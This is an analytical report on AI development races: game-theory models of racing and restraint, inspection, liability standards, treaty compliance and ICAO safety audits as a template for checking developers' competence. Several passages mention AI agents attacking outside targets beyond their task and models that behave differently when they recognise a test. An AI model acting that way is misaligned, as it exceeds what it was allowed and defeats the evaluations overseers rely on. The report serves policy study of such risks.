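The developer's threshold returns to 12.5 if inspectors prove that the rival is equally safe, and to 37.5 if they prove that it is perfectly safe, since coming second would then carry no danger. But if the inspectors find 0.72, the threshold falls to 2.5, so even an accurate inspection can make the race worse.

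A developer with consistent beliefs can't expect an inspection to reassure it. Its estimate of 0.75 is already an average of what inspectors might find, and each point up or down moves the threshold by the same amount, so the threshold it expects after an inspection is, on average, still 6.25. Inspections could help in two other ways. If developers habitually underrate each other, accurate findings will mostly raise their estimates. A rival that corrects the faults inspectors find also becomes safer. If it improves from 0.72 to 0.80, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 12.5, which makes correction at least as important as measurement.

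The rival will also read the findings. If inspectors put one developer at 0.80 and the other at 0.85, the less safe developer becomes more willing to wait, but the safer one now has proof that it is safer and wants to deploy first at a prize of about 5.9. That may be acceptable because the safer system comes first, but it comes much sooner than either developer would deploy without a rival.

### Learning how close a rival is

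Inspectors who study how a developer tests its systems will also learn something about what those systems can do. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so a leader that discovers a close rival drops most of them.

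Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a less gloomy result by allowing for luck, so that the more capable state doesn't always win. In their model, states that disclose their capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In one worked example, where full safety means giving up a lead of 1, openness is safer than secrecy if a lead of 0.1 gives a state less than about a 65% chance of winning. If the chance is higher, openness is more dangerous.

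They offer a historical case for each combination of openness and distance:

- *Secret and far apart.* In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that its own side was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four.
- *Open and close.* The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in full view in October 1957. The United States, which had given its own programme a low priority, launched a satellite four months later.
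- *Open and far apart.* Most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.
- *Secret and close.* South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own.

Because the four cases were chosen to fit the four combinations, they illustrate the model but don't test it. South Africa is also an awkward example to use in favour of secrecy, since its programme produced six nuclear weapons before the government dismantled them.

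Tan expects the effect of monitoring to change over time. While monitoring shows that a rival is years from deployment, a developer can ignore the race and wait until deploying is worth the risk. Near the end, the slower developer learns from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Inspections are therefore more likely to calm a race if they begin early than if they begin near its end.

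These findings concern capability, and a rival's capability is little evidence of how careful it is. But safety can have a similar effect. In Tan's model, raising both developers' safety from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the prize value at which they race from 12.5 to about 11.1. If the prize is worth 12, this improvement leads developers who would otherwise have held back to race, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states over risky technologies, also finds that when states are holding back the riskiest technologies, making them safer encourages states to use them, which can cancel some or all of the benefit.

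### If the rival might hold back

Tan's formula implies that OpenAI's loss of control over its agents should have increased its rivals' premium and made them hurry. Instead, at least in public, Amodei proposed slowing down together, which makes sense only if the other developers might agree.

Tan's model leaves out that possibility. It assumes that the race has already begun and that if one developer waits, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which states choose whether to race before the race starts. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first. A larger catastrophe does deter racing in this case, because a state that holds back may avoid it.

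Tan's formula extends to the cases in between. Let *q* be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will deploy if the developer waits. The expected loss from waiting is then *q*(1 − π_rival)*D*. With both developers at 0.8, the threshold is 12.5 if the rival is certain to deploy, 25 if the chances are even and 37.5 if the rival is certain to wait. Learning that a rival is at 0.72 instead of 0.8 lowers the threshold by 10 if the rival is certain to deploy, but only by 1 if it has a 10% chance of deploying. Bad news about a rival's competence is therefore much less dangerous when the developers trust each other to wait.

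Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this kind of trust is achievable. They describe the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma". In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by matching what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once both sides expect them. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too, so even quite poor verification could be enough.

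That generous margin depends on payoffs that both states would have to accept. Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed states that think a race might bring war, loss of control or the end of their political system. A state that thinks the danger is small and the prize is large may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and would then race even if it trusted the other side completely. In their example, the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. If the United States considers falling under China's power as bad as losing control, building looks safer.

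A sceptical state might still keep an agreement out of self-interest. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last report in a series on building verification into AI chips, set the value of keeping an agreement at 1. A state that cheats gets *U* if it wins the race that follows and nothing if it loses or if catastrophe strikes. It will therefore keep the agreement as long as *U* × (1 − its risk estimate) × its chance of winning is less than 1. If *U* is 1.5 and the state puts the risk at 10%, it will keep the agreement unless it has a better than 74% chance of winning. If it puts the risk at 1%, that threshold falls to 67%.

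A tenfold difference in risk estimates therefore matters little here. Quick detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning near 50%, which is low enough that both states would keep to the agreement. A larger prize is a greater threat to the agreement, since at a *U* of 2 the limits fall to 56% and 51%. The sceptic complies because it might lose the race, however risky it thinks AI is. However, the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. A state that would mind defeat less has more reason to break the agreement.

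### Two sides that fear catastrophe unequally

Roussel and colleagues, whose assumed 15% risk came up earlier, use that figure in a model that includes both the states that race regardless and the states that would wait for each other. Each of two states either pauses or races. A pausing state that wins does so safely, and a racing state has a better chance of winning but causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it does. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. The model has four possible outcomes:

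- *Safe Harmony.* Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe enough to pause whatever the other does.
- *Trust.* Each state pauses if the other does and races if the other does.
- *Preemption.* Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- *Subversion.* The leading state pauses while the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it.

When two states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, the model's formulas give a state that races against a pausing rival about an 82% chance of winning. In this case, both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, and both pause regardless of trust if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust. When *C* is 5, each state has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both pause and −0.33 if both race. A state that pauses while its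 rival races can expect −0.43, so neither wants to pause alone.

Subversion requires a gap in capability. If two states agree about the danger, *C* is 2.5, and one state would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, the stronger state pauses regardless of what the other does. It will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to accept the extra risk. The weaker state races because it would almost certainly lose a careful contest.

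Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and leave unequal beliefs to future work, but their formulas can be extended to cover such beliefs. In this extension, the states are still equally capable, but each acts on its own *C* and knows the other's.

| *C* for the first state | *C* for the second state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | The first pauses, the second races |
| 5 | 1 | Both race |
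| 5 | 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 10 | 5 | Both pause |

A state with a *C* of 5 would pause alongside a partner with the same *C*, but it races against a sceptic, even one that doesn't cheat or threaten anyone. The same race can start when neither state is a sceptic. If two states at 5 each mistake the other for a state at 1, both will race, and neither will learn that the other would have paused. Learning a rival's real risk estimate could prevent this, although it could also confirm that the rival is a sceptic.

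The extension also works for disagreement about probability. Suppose both states put *C* at 10 but disagree about how likely a racing winner is to cause a catastrophe. A state that puts the probability below about 3.5% races whatever its rival does, one that puts it above about 13.7% pauses whatever its rival does, and one in between does what its rival does. The sceptical and worried forecasters of 2023, at 0.12% and 20%, would fall on opposite sides of that range, although they were estimating something broader than the result of a single race. A state at 0.12% would agree to pause only if it thought a catastrophe was more than 300 times as bad as winning is good. Someone who takes human extinction seriously might well think that, but a government concerned mainly with its position among other states might not.

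### The most optimistic developer decides

With more than two developers, the one with the lowest risk estimate can set the pace for the rest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants what is best for everyone and acts only if it judges the step to be good. Their judgments contain random errors, so a harmful step can happen if just one member is mistakenly optimistic enough to take it.

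If *N* actors each have an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With a 10% chance of error each, that is 41% for five actors and 65% for ten. A group of careful, well-meaning developers can therefore be much more likely to take a harmful step than any one of them alone.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. AI developers read much of the same research and run similar tests, so their errors probably overlap, and the chance that at least one of five makes a mistake would be between 10% and 41%. More overlap lowers that chance, but it also makes it more likely that all of them make the same mistake and nobody objects.

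Tan presents the saviour premium as a version of this curse, but the two work differently. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the value of a step doesn't depend on who takes it, and harm comes from honest mistakes about that value. The premium exists because a developer thinks it matters a lot who goes first. A developer can have both problems if it underestimates the danger of its own system and overestimates the danger of everyone else's.

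One remedy is for the actors to share their evidence before anyone decides. Another is for each actor to discount its own judgment by asking, before it goes ahead alone, what it would believe if everyone else had looked at the question and declined. In one example with four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in its estimate. The actors can also agree to follow a majority vote or some other shared procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. Their conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for going ahead. Zuckerberg thinks each AI company should make its own technology safe, which amounts to declining any such procedure.

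One objection is that many advances came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, but reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies needed some counterweight to strong pressures towards conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. The curse can also work in reverse. If a step needs everyone's consent, one mistaken pessimist can block it, and five actors who each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good step harmful will block it 41% of the time. A sceptical developer may fear this from a joint slowdown. But the group can later reverse a mistaken block, unlike a catastrophe.

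*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the curse does not affect all collective action, because actors who know they are fallible would act less often. But to correct for it, a developer has to discover that it is more optimistic than the others and then treat their doubts as evidence. Publishing risk estimates would help developers discover this. The eight-week forecasting experiment suggests that treating those doubts as evidence is harder, since each side understood the other's arguments but hardly changed its estimates.

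### What people do when they share a risk

These models assume that people weigh probabilities and payoffs consistently, an assumption that researchers have tested in laboratory games with real money. In the best-known design, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, each member of a group of six starts with €40 and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group collects €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability announced in advance. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later experiment with the same game, summarises the 2008 results. When the probability of loss was 90%, only about half of the groups reached the target. Across all three versions, with loss probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, most groups failed.

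A player who pays a fair share of €20 into a successful group keeps €20. A player who pays nothing into a failed group keeps €40 if the loss doesn't happen, which is worth €4 on average if the probability of loss is 90%, and €36 if it is 10%. So at 10%, the members of a group do better on average by ignoring the target, like developer B, whose low risk estimate made waiting unattractive. At 90%, everyone does better if the group succeeds, and the failures look more like a trust dilemma, because a player who expects the others to fall short has no reason to pay.

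The games also suggest that cooperation is easier when players know how much the group must contribute to prevent a catastrophe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups almost always avoided the catastrophe when they knew this threshold exactly, but cooperation collapsed when they did not. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. Players who know the threshold can see that the group needs every contribution, but when it is unknown, a small shortfall might do no harm, so each player is tempted to leave contributing to the others.

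Nobody knows at what level of capability, or with how little testing, an AI system becomes uncontrollable, and rival developers with different risk estimates will place that point differently. An agreed limit, such as a fixed set of tests that every system must pass before release, could give them something definite to coordinate on despite this uncertainty. Developers would still be tempted to pass the tests and then take risks that the tests don't cover.

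Players in these games usually face the same stated risk. The later experiment with Milinski's design varied their wealth instead. Its six players started with between €20 and €60, and all faced a 90% probability of loss. They did not share the effort fairly. Developers with unequal resources may similarly disagree about who should bear the losses from waiting, even if they agree about the danger.

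*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which groups, including groups from different cultures, did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects. Communication kept cooperative players contributing even after their group had fallen behind, but it did not change committed free riders. The paper concludes that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. That advice suits a common fund, where generous players can make up for what others fail to pay, but in an AI race, extra care by four developers can't make up for a careless deployment by a fifth.

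## What it means to check competence instead of intent

The other four developers would want to find out how careful the fifth is. Good intentions don't guarantee care, so they would have to check its competence, meaning its ability to find, judge and control a danger. Outsiders can examine each part of competence separately.

### The parts of competence

- *Knowledge of the danger.* The developer knows how its systems could go wrong and has looked for signs that they are doing so. If it has never tested whether its models behave differently when they recognise a test, it has a gap here, however low it thinks the risk is.
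- *Qualified staff.* It has enough people who can design such tests and interpret the results, and they have time to do so before a release.
- *Controls that work.* A written rule that AI agents must stay within their assigned task is not a control unless something stops them when they stray.
- *Authority to stop.* Someone whose pay and career don't depend on the release can halt it, and the rest of the company obeys.
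- *Correction of known faults.* The developer fixes the cause of a fault by a set date, then checks that the fix worked.

ICAO divides a state's oversight of aviation safety into eight "critical elements" that cover much of the same ground.

One weak part can make a developer mishandle a fault even if the others work. If all five parts must work for it to handle a fault properly, and each works 90% of the time independently of the others, it will handle only 59% of faults properly. OpenAI's controls failed when its agents attacked outside targets. The company later paused training, which suggests that someone there has the authority to stop it, but not that they would have done so without an embarrassing incident.

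A developer can do well on all five parts and still put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. Its inspectors can ask whether it has done the work that would justify that figure, without having to dispute the figure itself.

### Competence checks and intent checks

| | Competence check | Intent check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this developer find and control a dangerous fault? | Is this developer secretly breaking its commitments? |
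| Evidence | Staff at work, test results, past incidents, records of repairs | Measurements that contradict declarations, traces of undeclared work |
| Help from the developer | Candour about its own weaknesses | Access, but inspectors take nothing on trust |
| Typical false alarm | A sound but unusual method looks like a fault | An honest mistake looks like cheating |
| Typical miss | Good paperwork hides controls that fail in practice | A project that keeps every promise but is dangerously run |

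A false alarm can do much more damage when checking intent than when checking competence. If reviewers wrongly criticise a sound method, the developer argues with them or wastes some money changing it. But if inspectors mistake a developer's error for cheating, its rivals may decide that the agreement has failed and start racing.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes a case in which even a scrupulous party could have appeared to be cheating. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a missile defence in space, but Congress insisted on a reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that barred testing the components of such a system. A special legal unit in the Defense Department conscientiously reviewed each planned test against intricate internal rules. But the rules were secret and often depended on design limits that outsiders couldn't necessarily observe,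 so Soviet observers would have struggled to tell a permitted test from a forbidden one.

An intent check can also miss a growing danger when every party keeps to limits that are too loose. Chayes and Chayes used whaling as an example in 1993, believing that members of the International Whaling Convention had kept fully to their catch quotas and that the whale population had crashed because the quotas were too high. Later disclosures showed that the Soviet Union had taken well over 100,000 whales that it never reported. Whaling therefore needed checks both for cheating and for whether the quotas were low enough.

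Reviewers checking competence learn most when staff volunteer their mistakes. If the reviewers also check intent during the same visit, staff will volunteer fewer, because the reviewers might report a mistake as evidence of bad faith.

### A standard that works on a sceptic

Reviewers need a standard of care to measure a developer against. This is the set of precautions that an actor must take, whatever its own estimate of the risk. Courts have long used such standards to decide whether someone was negligent, meaning that they took less care than required, without having to show that anyone intended harm.

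Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for negligence in the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). A tug's crew had removed a mooring line, and a barge broke free and sank with nobody on board. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone there. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

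Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the one economists now use. The modern version compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Developers A and B used the same comparison to decide whether to wait.

The test doesn't require every possible precaution. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, and high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected loss is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

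Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer 30 and cuts the chance of a loss of 1,000 from 10% to 2%. The expected loss falls from 100 to 20, a saving of 80, so skipping the precaution is negligent. But a sceptical developer believes the precaution cuts the chance from 1% to 0.2%. It expects to save only 8, so it skips the precaution even if it would have to pay for all the harm. The table shows what the sceptic expects to lose under four different rules.

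| Rule | If it skips the precaution | If it takes the precaution | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for all harm (strict liability) | 10 | 32 | skips |
| It pays for harm only if it missed the standard (negligence) | 10 | 30 | skips |
| It pays a certain penalty of 50 for missing the standard | 50 | 30 | complies |
| It pays the certain penalty and for all harm | 60 | 32 | complies |

In the usual theory, strict liability and negligence both produce the right amount of care, but the proof in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) assumes that the injurer knows the true probability of harm. The sceptic in the example doesn't, and under both rules it pays only after an accident, so it discounts the payment by the same low probability that led it to dismiss the danger. The penalty of 50 doesn't depend on an accident, so even a developer that puts the risk at zero would rather spend 30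 than lose 50.

Shavell makes the same distinction in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Regulators usually check conduct whether or not it has caused harm, whereas courts judge negligence only after harm has occurred. He considers this an advantage of the negligence rule because courts have fewer cases to examine and can look at each more closely. However, that saving matters little if the first accident could be catastrophic.

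A court could instead threaten damages larger than the harm. To deter the sceptic at 1%, damages under the negligence rule would have to exceed 3,000, which is three times the loss. For a developer at 0.12%, the median sceptic's estimate in the eight-week forecasting experiment, they would have to exceed 25 times the loss. The court would need to know what each developer believed, and the developer would need to be able to pay. Lawyers call an injurer that can't pay in full "judgment-proof". A developer that accepts the 10% estimate but has only 200 to lose also skips the precaution, because it expects skipping to cost it only 20 under the negligence rule. It could, however, afford a penalty of 50.

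The penalty does have to be fairly certain. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, a penalty of 50 is worth 25 on average, and a developer that sees no risk will skip the precaution. Inspectors have to catch more than 60% to change that decision. Developers can learn from experience how often inspectors catch violations, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. After a few rounds of inspection, even two companies that have argued about misalignment for years could probably agree on whether inspectors catch many violations.

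Research on accidents with unknown probabilities gives some support to standards of conduct. Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, finds that optimistic injurers take less care as uncertainty about these probabilities grows, and that negligence rules are more robust to this uncertainty than strict liability. Chakravarty and Kelsey, in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, also conclude that negligence rules are likely to work better than strict liability, and propose adding punitive damages.

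Franzoni (2024) disagrees about the case closest to the sceptical developer's, in which the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victim does. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* considers injurers and victims with different but reasonable beliefs about a risk, and in this case it favours strict liability with damages larger than the harm. The injurer can promise a large payment because it thinks it will probably never have to pay, and the worried victim values the promise highly, so both think they have gained. This reasoning suits a faulty product much better than a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave few people to collect.

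Franzoni's analysis also shows that people can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree on what to do. If one developer thinks a precaution cuts the risk from 20% to 12% and another thinks it cuts the risk from 10% to 2%, both expect a reduction of 8 percentage points, and both take the precaution. They act differently only if they disagree about how much the precaution helps.

Standards of conduct also have gaps. They can cover only what inspectors can observe, which excludes behavior such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, an example from Shavell. They also tend to govern how carefully people do something rather than how often they do it. In the earlier example, a developer that takes the precaution still faces a 2% chance of disaster in each training run. Ten careful runs would carry about an 18% chance in total, compared with 10% for a single careless run.

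### Whose estimate goes into the standard

With a standard in place, a worried developer doesn't have to convince a sceptical one that AI is dangerous before the sceptic takes precautions. But they still have to agree on the standard, which will reflect somebody's estimate of the risk. If the precaution costing 30 removes 80% of the risk, it is worth taking only when the risk without it is above 3.75%. Anyone who insists on it for safety's sake is treating the risk as at least that high. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% will think that requiring the precaution wastes 22 each time, and may be right.

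Moving the disagreement into a negotiation still has advantages. The developers argue once, before anyone has a system ready for release, rather than at every launch. They can also trade, so a sceptic might accept a precaution it considers wasteful because its rival must take it too, or in exchange for something else it wants. Inspectors can then check whether a developer ran the required tests without settling what its p(doom) should be.

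It is less clear who should write the standard. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that bear on the choice between regulating conduct and making people pay for harm:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay for the harm
- whether anyone would sue
- how much each system costs to run

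AI developers know their systems best, which favours letting them choose their own precautions. The argument for imposing rules is that developers could not pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause. One compromise is to let each developer choose its precautions and defend them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, though somebody still has to decide how safe is acceptable.

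Negotiators could avoid the dispute by requiring only precautions that every developer already thinks worthwhile, but if each developer bears the losses it causes, the agreement would change nothing. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs 5 and removes 60% of the risk. The sceptic, who puts the risk at 1%, expects to save 6, and a developer who puts it at 10% expects to save 60. Both would sign and inspectors would find perfect compliance, but both developers would have taken the precaution anyway.

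### Why states break agreements

Scholars of international relations disagree about how common such empty agreements are. Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They cite a survey of 200 years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, which found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of compliance. They think apparent breaches usually come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time a society and its economy take to change.

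Capacity matters more for some promises than for others. Any government can keep a promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it only has to refrain. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% is harder to keep, because power companies and motorists produce the emissions. To control them, the government has to build a regulator with scientific judgement, administrative skill and money. A promise to hold AI companies to a safety standard is of this second kind, and a government could break it unintentionally because it lacks the capacity to enforce the standard.

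Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance with treaties. They treat the tendency to comply as a useful assumption and don't claim to have proved it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but doubt that this means much. They imagine a school board that cuts an orchestra's rehearsals. A board member later hears few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may comply because those treaties require so little of them.

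Downs and colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how much it requires states to change what they would have done without it. An easy precaution that developers would have taken anyway has no depth by this measure. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had little depth because it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

A deeper agreement makes cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues model two states that begin with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of an endless one can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

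Their historical evidence includes the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an ambitious attempt to limit warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20% larger than announced, which is hard to attribute to ambiguity or incompetence. Chayes and Chayes's explanations don't fit every environmental agreement either. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave its members enough time, and the more capable governments did not comply better than the rest. However, Downs and colleagues acknowledge that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

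The rules for oil tankers are a good example of an enforceable standard. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water instead. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet almost every owner complied. Other scholars had credited this success to greater openness, since a missing tank is easier to spot than an illegal discharge. Downs and colleagues reply that openness worked because ports could turn away a tanker without the right certificate or detain it, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. As with the penalty of 50, the operator of a detained ship lost money whether or not the ship had spilled any oil.

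If Chayes and Chayes are right, inspectors should focus on finding what a party is unable to do. The parties should then clarify the rules and provide money or expertise, and they will seldom need penalties. If Downs and colleagues are right, that approach works only while the rules require little, and stricter rules need stronger penalties.

Both accounts could be true of different parties to the same AI agreement. The precaution costing 30 is shallow for a developer that puts the risk at 10%, because that developer wants to take it anyway and may need only help to do it well. The same precaution is deep for the sceptic, which expects to lose 22 by complying even if it has to pay for all harm. Technical help won't change the sceptic's mind unless it makes the precaution much cheaper.

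### Hard cases

Competence is harder to separate from intent when a developer chooses to be incompetent. It might avoid testing its models for deception because it would rather not know the result. Inspectors don't need to prove this motive, because the missing test leaves a gap in the developer's knowledge whatever the reason. But if inspectors punish developers for bad results, developers will run fewer tests. Inspectors should therefore penalise a developer more for skipping a test than for finding a problem that it reports and acts on. They also need their own list of tests, since a developer can run dozens and choose only ones it expects to pass.

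A company that deliberately underfunds its safety team looks much like one that can't recruit, because both have too few specialists, late reviews and a growing list of unfixed faults. Inspectors can report the shortage without knowing the reason, but the reason matters when they recommend a remedy. Lending experts to a company that can't hire them solves its problem, but a company that doesn't want a strong safety team may accept the experts and cut its own safety budget by the same amount.

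Follow-up visits help to distinguish inability from unwillingness. If a fault remains after a developer has had money, advice and reasonable time to fix it, inability becomes a less convincing explanation, and a penalty becomes more appropriate than further help. Inspectors can therefore start with the help that Chayes and Chayes favour and move to the penalties that Downs and colleagues favour if the fault remains. There may not be enough time for this if a developer is close to deploying a dangerous system. In that case, the developer should have to delay deployment until it has corrected the fault.

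A developer could also claim incompetence to hide a deliberate breach. For example, one that secretly exceeds a limit on training might blame poor record-keeping. Chayes and Chayes compare a lack of capacity to a legal defence that excuses a breach only if the party acted in good faith, but a rival would doubt the developer's good faith.

Accepting doubtful excuses can invite worse behaviour. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required each country to put certain large radars on the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably within the rules, and the United States did not react. The next one, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was about 700 kilometres from the border. Some observers thought the Soviet Union had deliberately tested the limits with the earlier sites, and that American silence had encouraged it to go further.

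Developers gain less by passing off deceit as error if rivals attach the same consequence to both. A developer that can't keep reliable records of its training runs should not start another until it can, whatever the reason for the failure. Similarly, a port can detain a tanker for lacking a certificate without finding out why the certificate is missing. However, this rule only helps once someone has noticed a problem, so it won't uncover a training run that the developer has hidden.

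Sincere staff can also work for reckless leaders. Inspectors might find excellent specialists, honest records and effective monitoring at a company whose chief executive will disregard them all when a rival gets close. Interviews with the safety team would be falsely reassuring. The inspectors should ask for examples of releases that the team opposed, and find out who decided, how long any delay lasted and what happened to the people who objected. They should also check whether the chief executive can overrule or dismiss objectors without anyone else's approval.

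Even a good record on these points may not predict what leaders will do at the end of a race, when they have the most to gain from going ahead. Amodei's conditions for avoiding loss of control include a developer's willingness to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and no test of skill can establish that. The parties can rely less on that willingness by giving an outside body the power to block a release.

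### How far inspectors can ignore intent

Inspectors can usually decide whether a developer meets a standard of care without knowing its intentions, but they do have to know whether it is telling them the truth. Falsified test results would defeat a competence check, so inspectors need to repeat a sample of the tests themselves and speak to staff in private. This is much less work than searching for a secret project, because they already know which systems and records to examine.

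Finding undeclared work still calls for safeguards inspection, such as the tracking of specialised chips that Scher and colleagues propose. A competence check can't replace inspection, and the developers with the most to hide may be the most willing to offer a check instead. But if rivals mainly fear each other's carelessness, a competence check addresses that fear, and they can begin one without first accusing anyone of bad faith.

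## How ICAO audits states' aviation safety oversight

Since January 1999, ICAO has audited governments' competence to oversee aviation safety through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). The auditors examine the public authority that licenses a country's pilots, approves its airlines and inspects their aircraft, to determine whether it can find and stop unsafe practices. They don't inspect the airlines themselves or question whether the government wants flights to be safe. For most of ICAO's history, states accepted no such audits. They accept them now even though they guard their sovereignty closely and a bad result can lose their airlines valuable routes.

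### Taking states at their word

The 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, leaves each state to oversee its own airlines. ICAO writes the safety standards, and a state that departs from one must notify ICAO immediately. If a state sends no notice, others are supposed to assume that it complies. Blumenkron (2009), in *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight*, finds doubts about this assumption as early as 1953, when ICAO's Assembly of member states noted that it had little evidence that states were following the standards. Later Assemblies kept raising the problem without solving it. Auditors eventually found that over half of the states they visited had no formal procedure for comparing ICAO's standards with their own rules. Such a state could break a standard without knowing it, so the lack of a notice was weak evidence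 that it complied.

At the 1992 Assembly, members said they were worried that some states seemed unable to carry out their oversight duties, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. The Assembly urged states to review their laws and procedures and asked ICAO's governing Council to study whether an international body could monitor them.

The United States had already begun to act alone. After several crashes involving foreign airlines, its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started to assess whether other governments oversaw their airlines properly. A foreign airline needed a permit to fly to the United States, and a bad assessment of its government could block it. The FAA began publishing the results in 1994. *The Legitimacy of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit* (Detra, 2006) recounts that other governments mostly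 agreed that states should meet ICAO's standards but didn't want a single country to police them.

ICAO first responded with a voluntary programme, which began work in March 1996. A state could ask ICAO for an assessment, and nobody else saw the results. ICAO carried out 67 assessments within two years, and *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* describes them as confirming a worldwide problem. Warwick reported in *Flight International* that 85 of ICAO's 185 members had asked for an assessment by October 1998. A voluntary programme could provide no information about the other 100.

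In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and recommended compulsory audits of every state. ICAO's Assembly agreed on 2 October 1998, adopting Resolution A32-11 without a vote. The resolution called for "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits from 1 January 1999.

### Why states agreed

American pressure was probably the main reason states accepted compulsory audits. ICAO's members had worried about compliance for about forty years and done little, yet they agreed to the audits some six years after the American programme began. The air-law scholar Michael Milde, whom Detra quotes, called the American action a "potent catalyst". An airline's access to the American market now depended on its government's oversight, and an ICAO audit at least offered that government a more neutral assessment. Assad Kotaite, then president of ICAO's Council, told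 Warwick that ICAO itself had initiated the move to compulsory audits. ICAO may well have drafted the plan, but that doesn't explain why states accepted it when they did.

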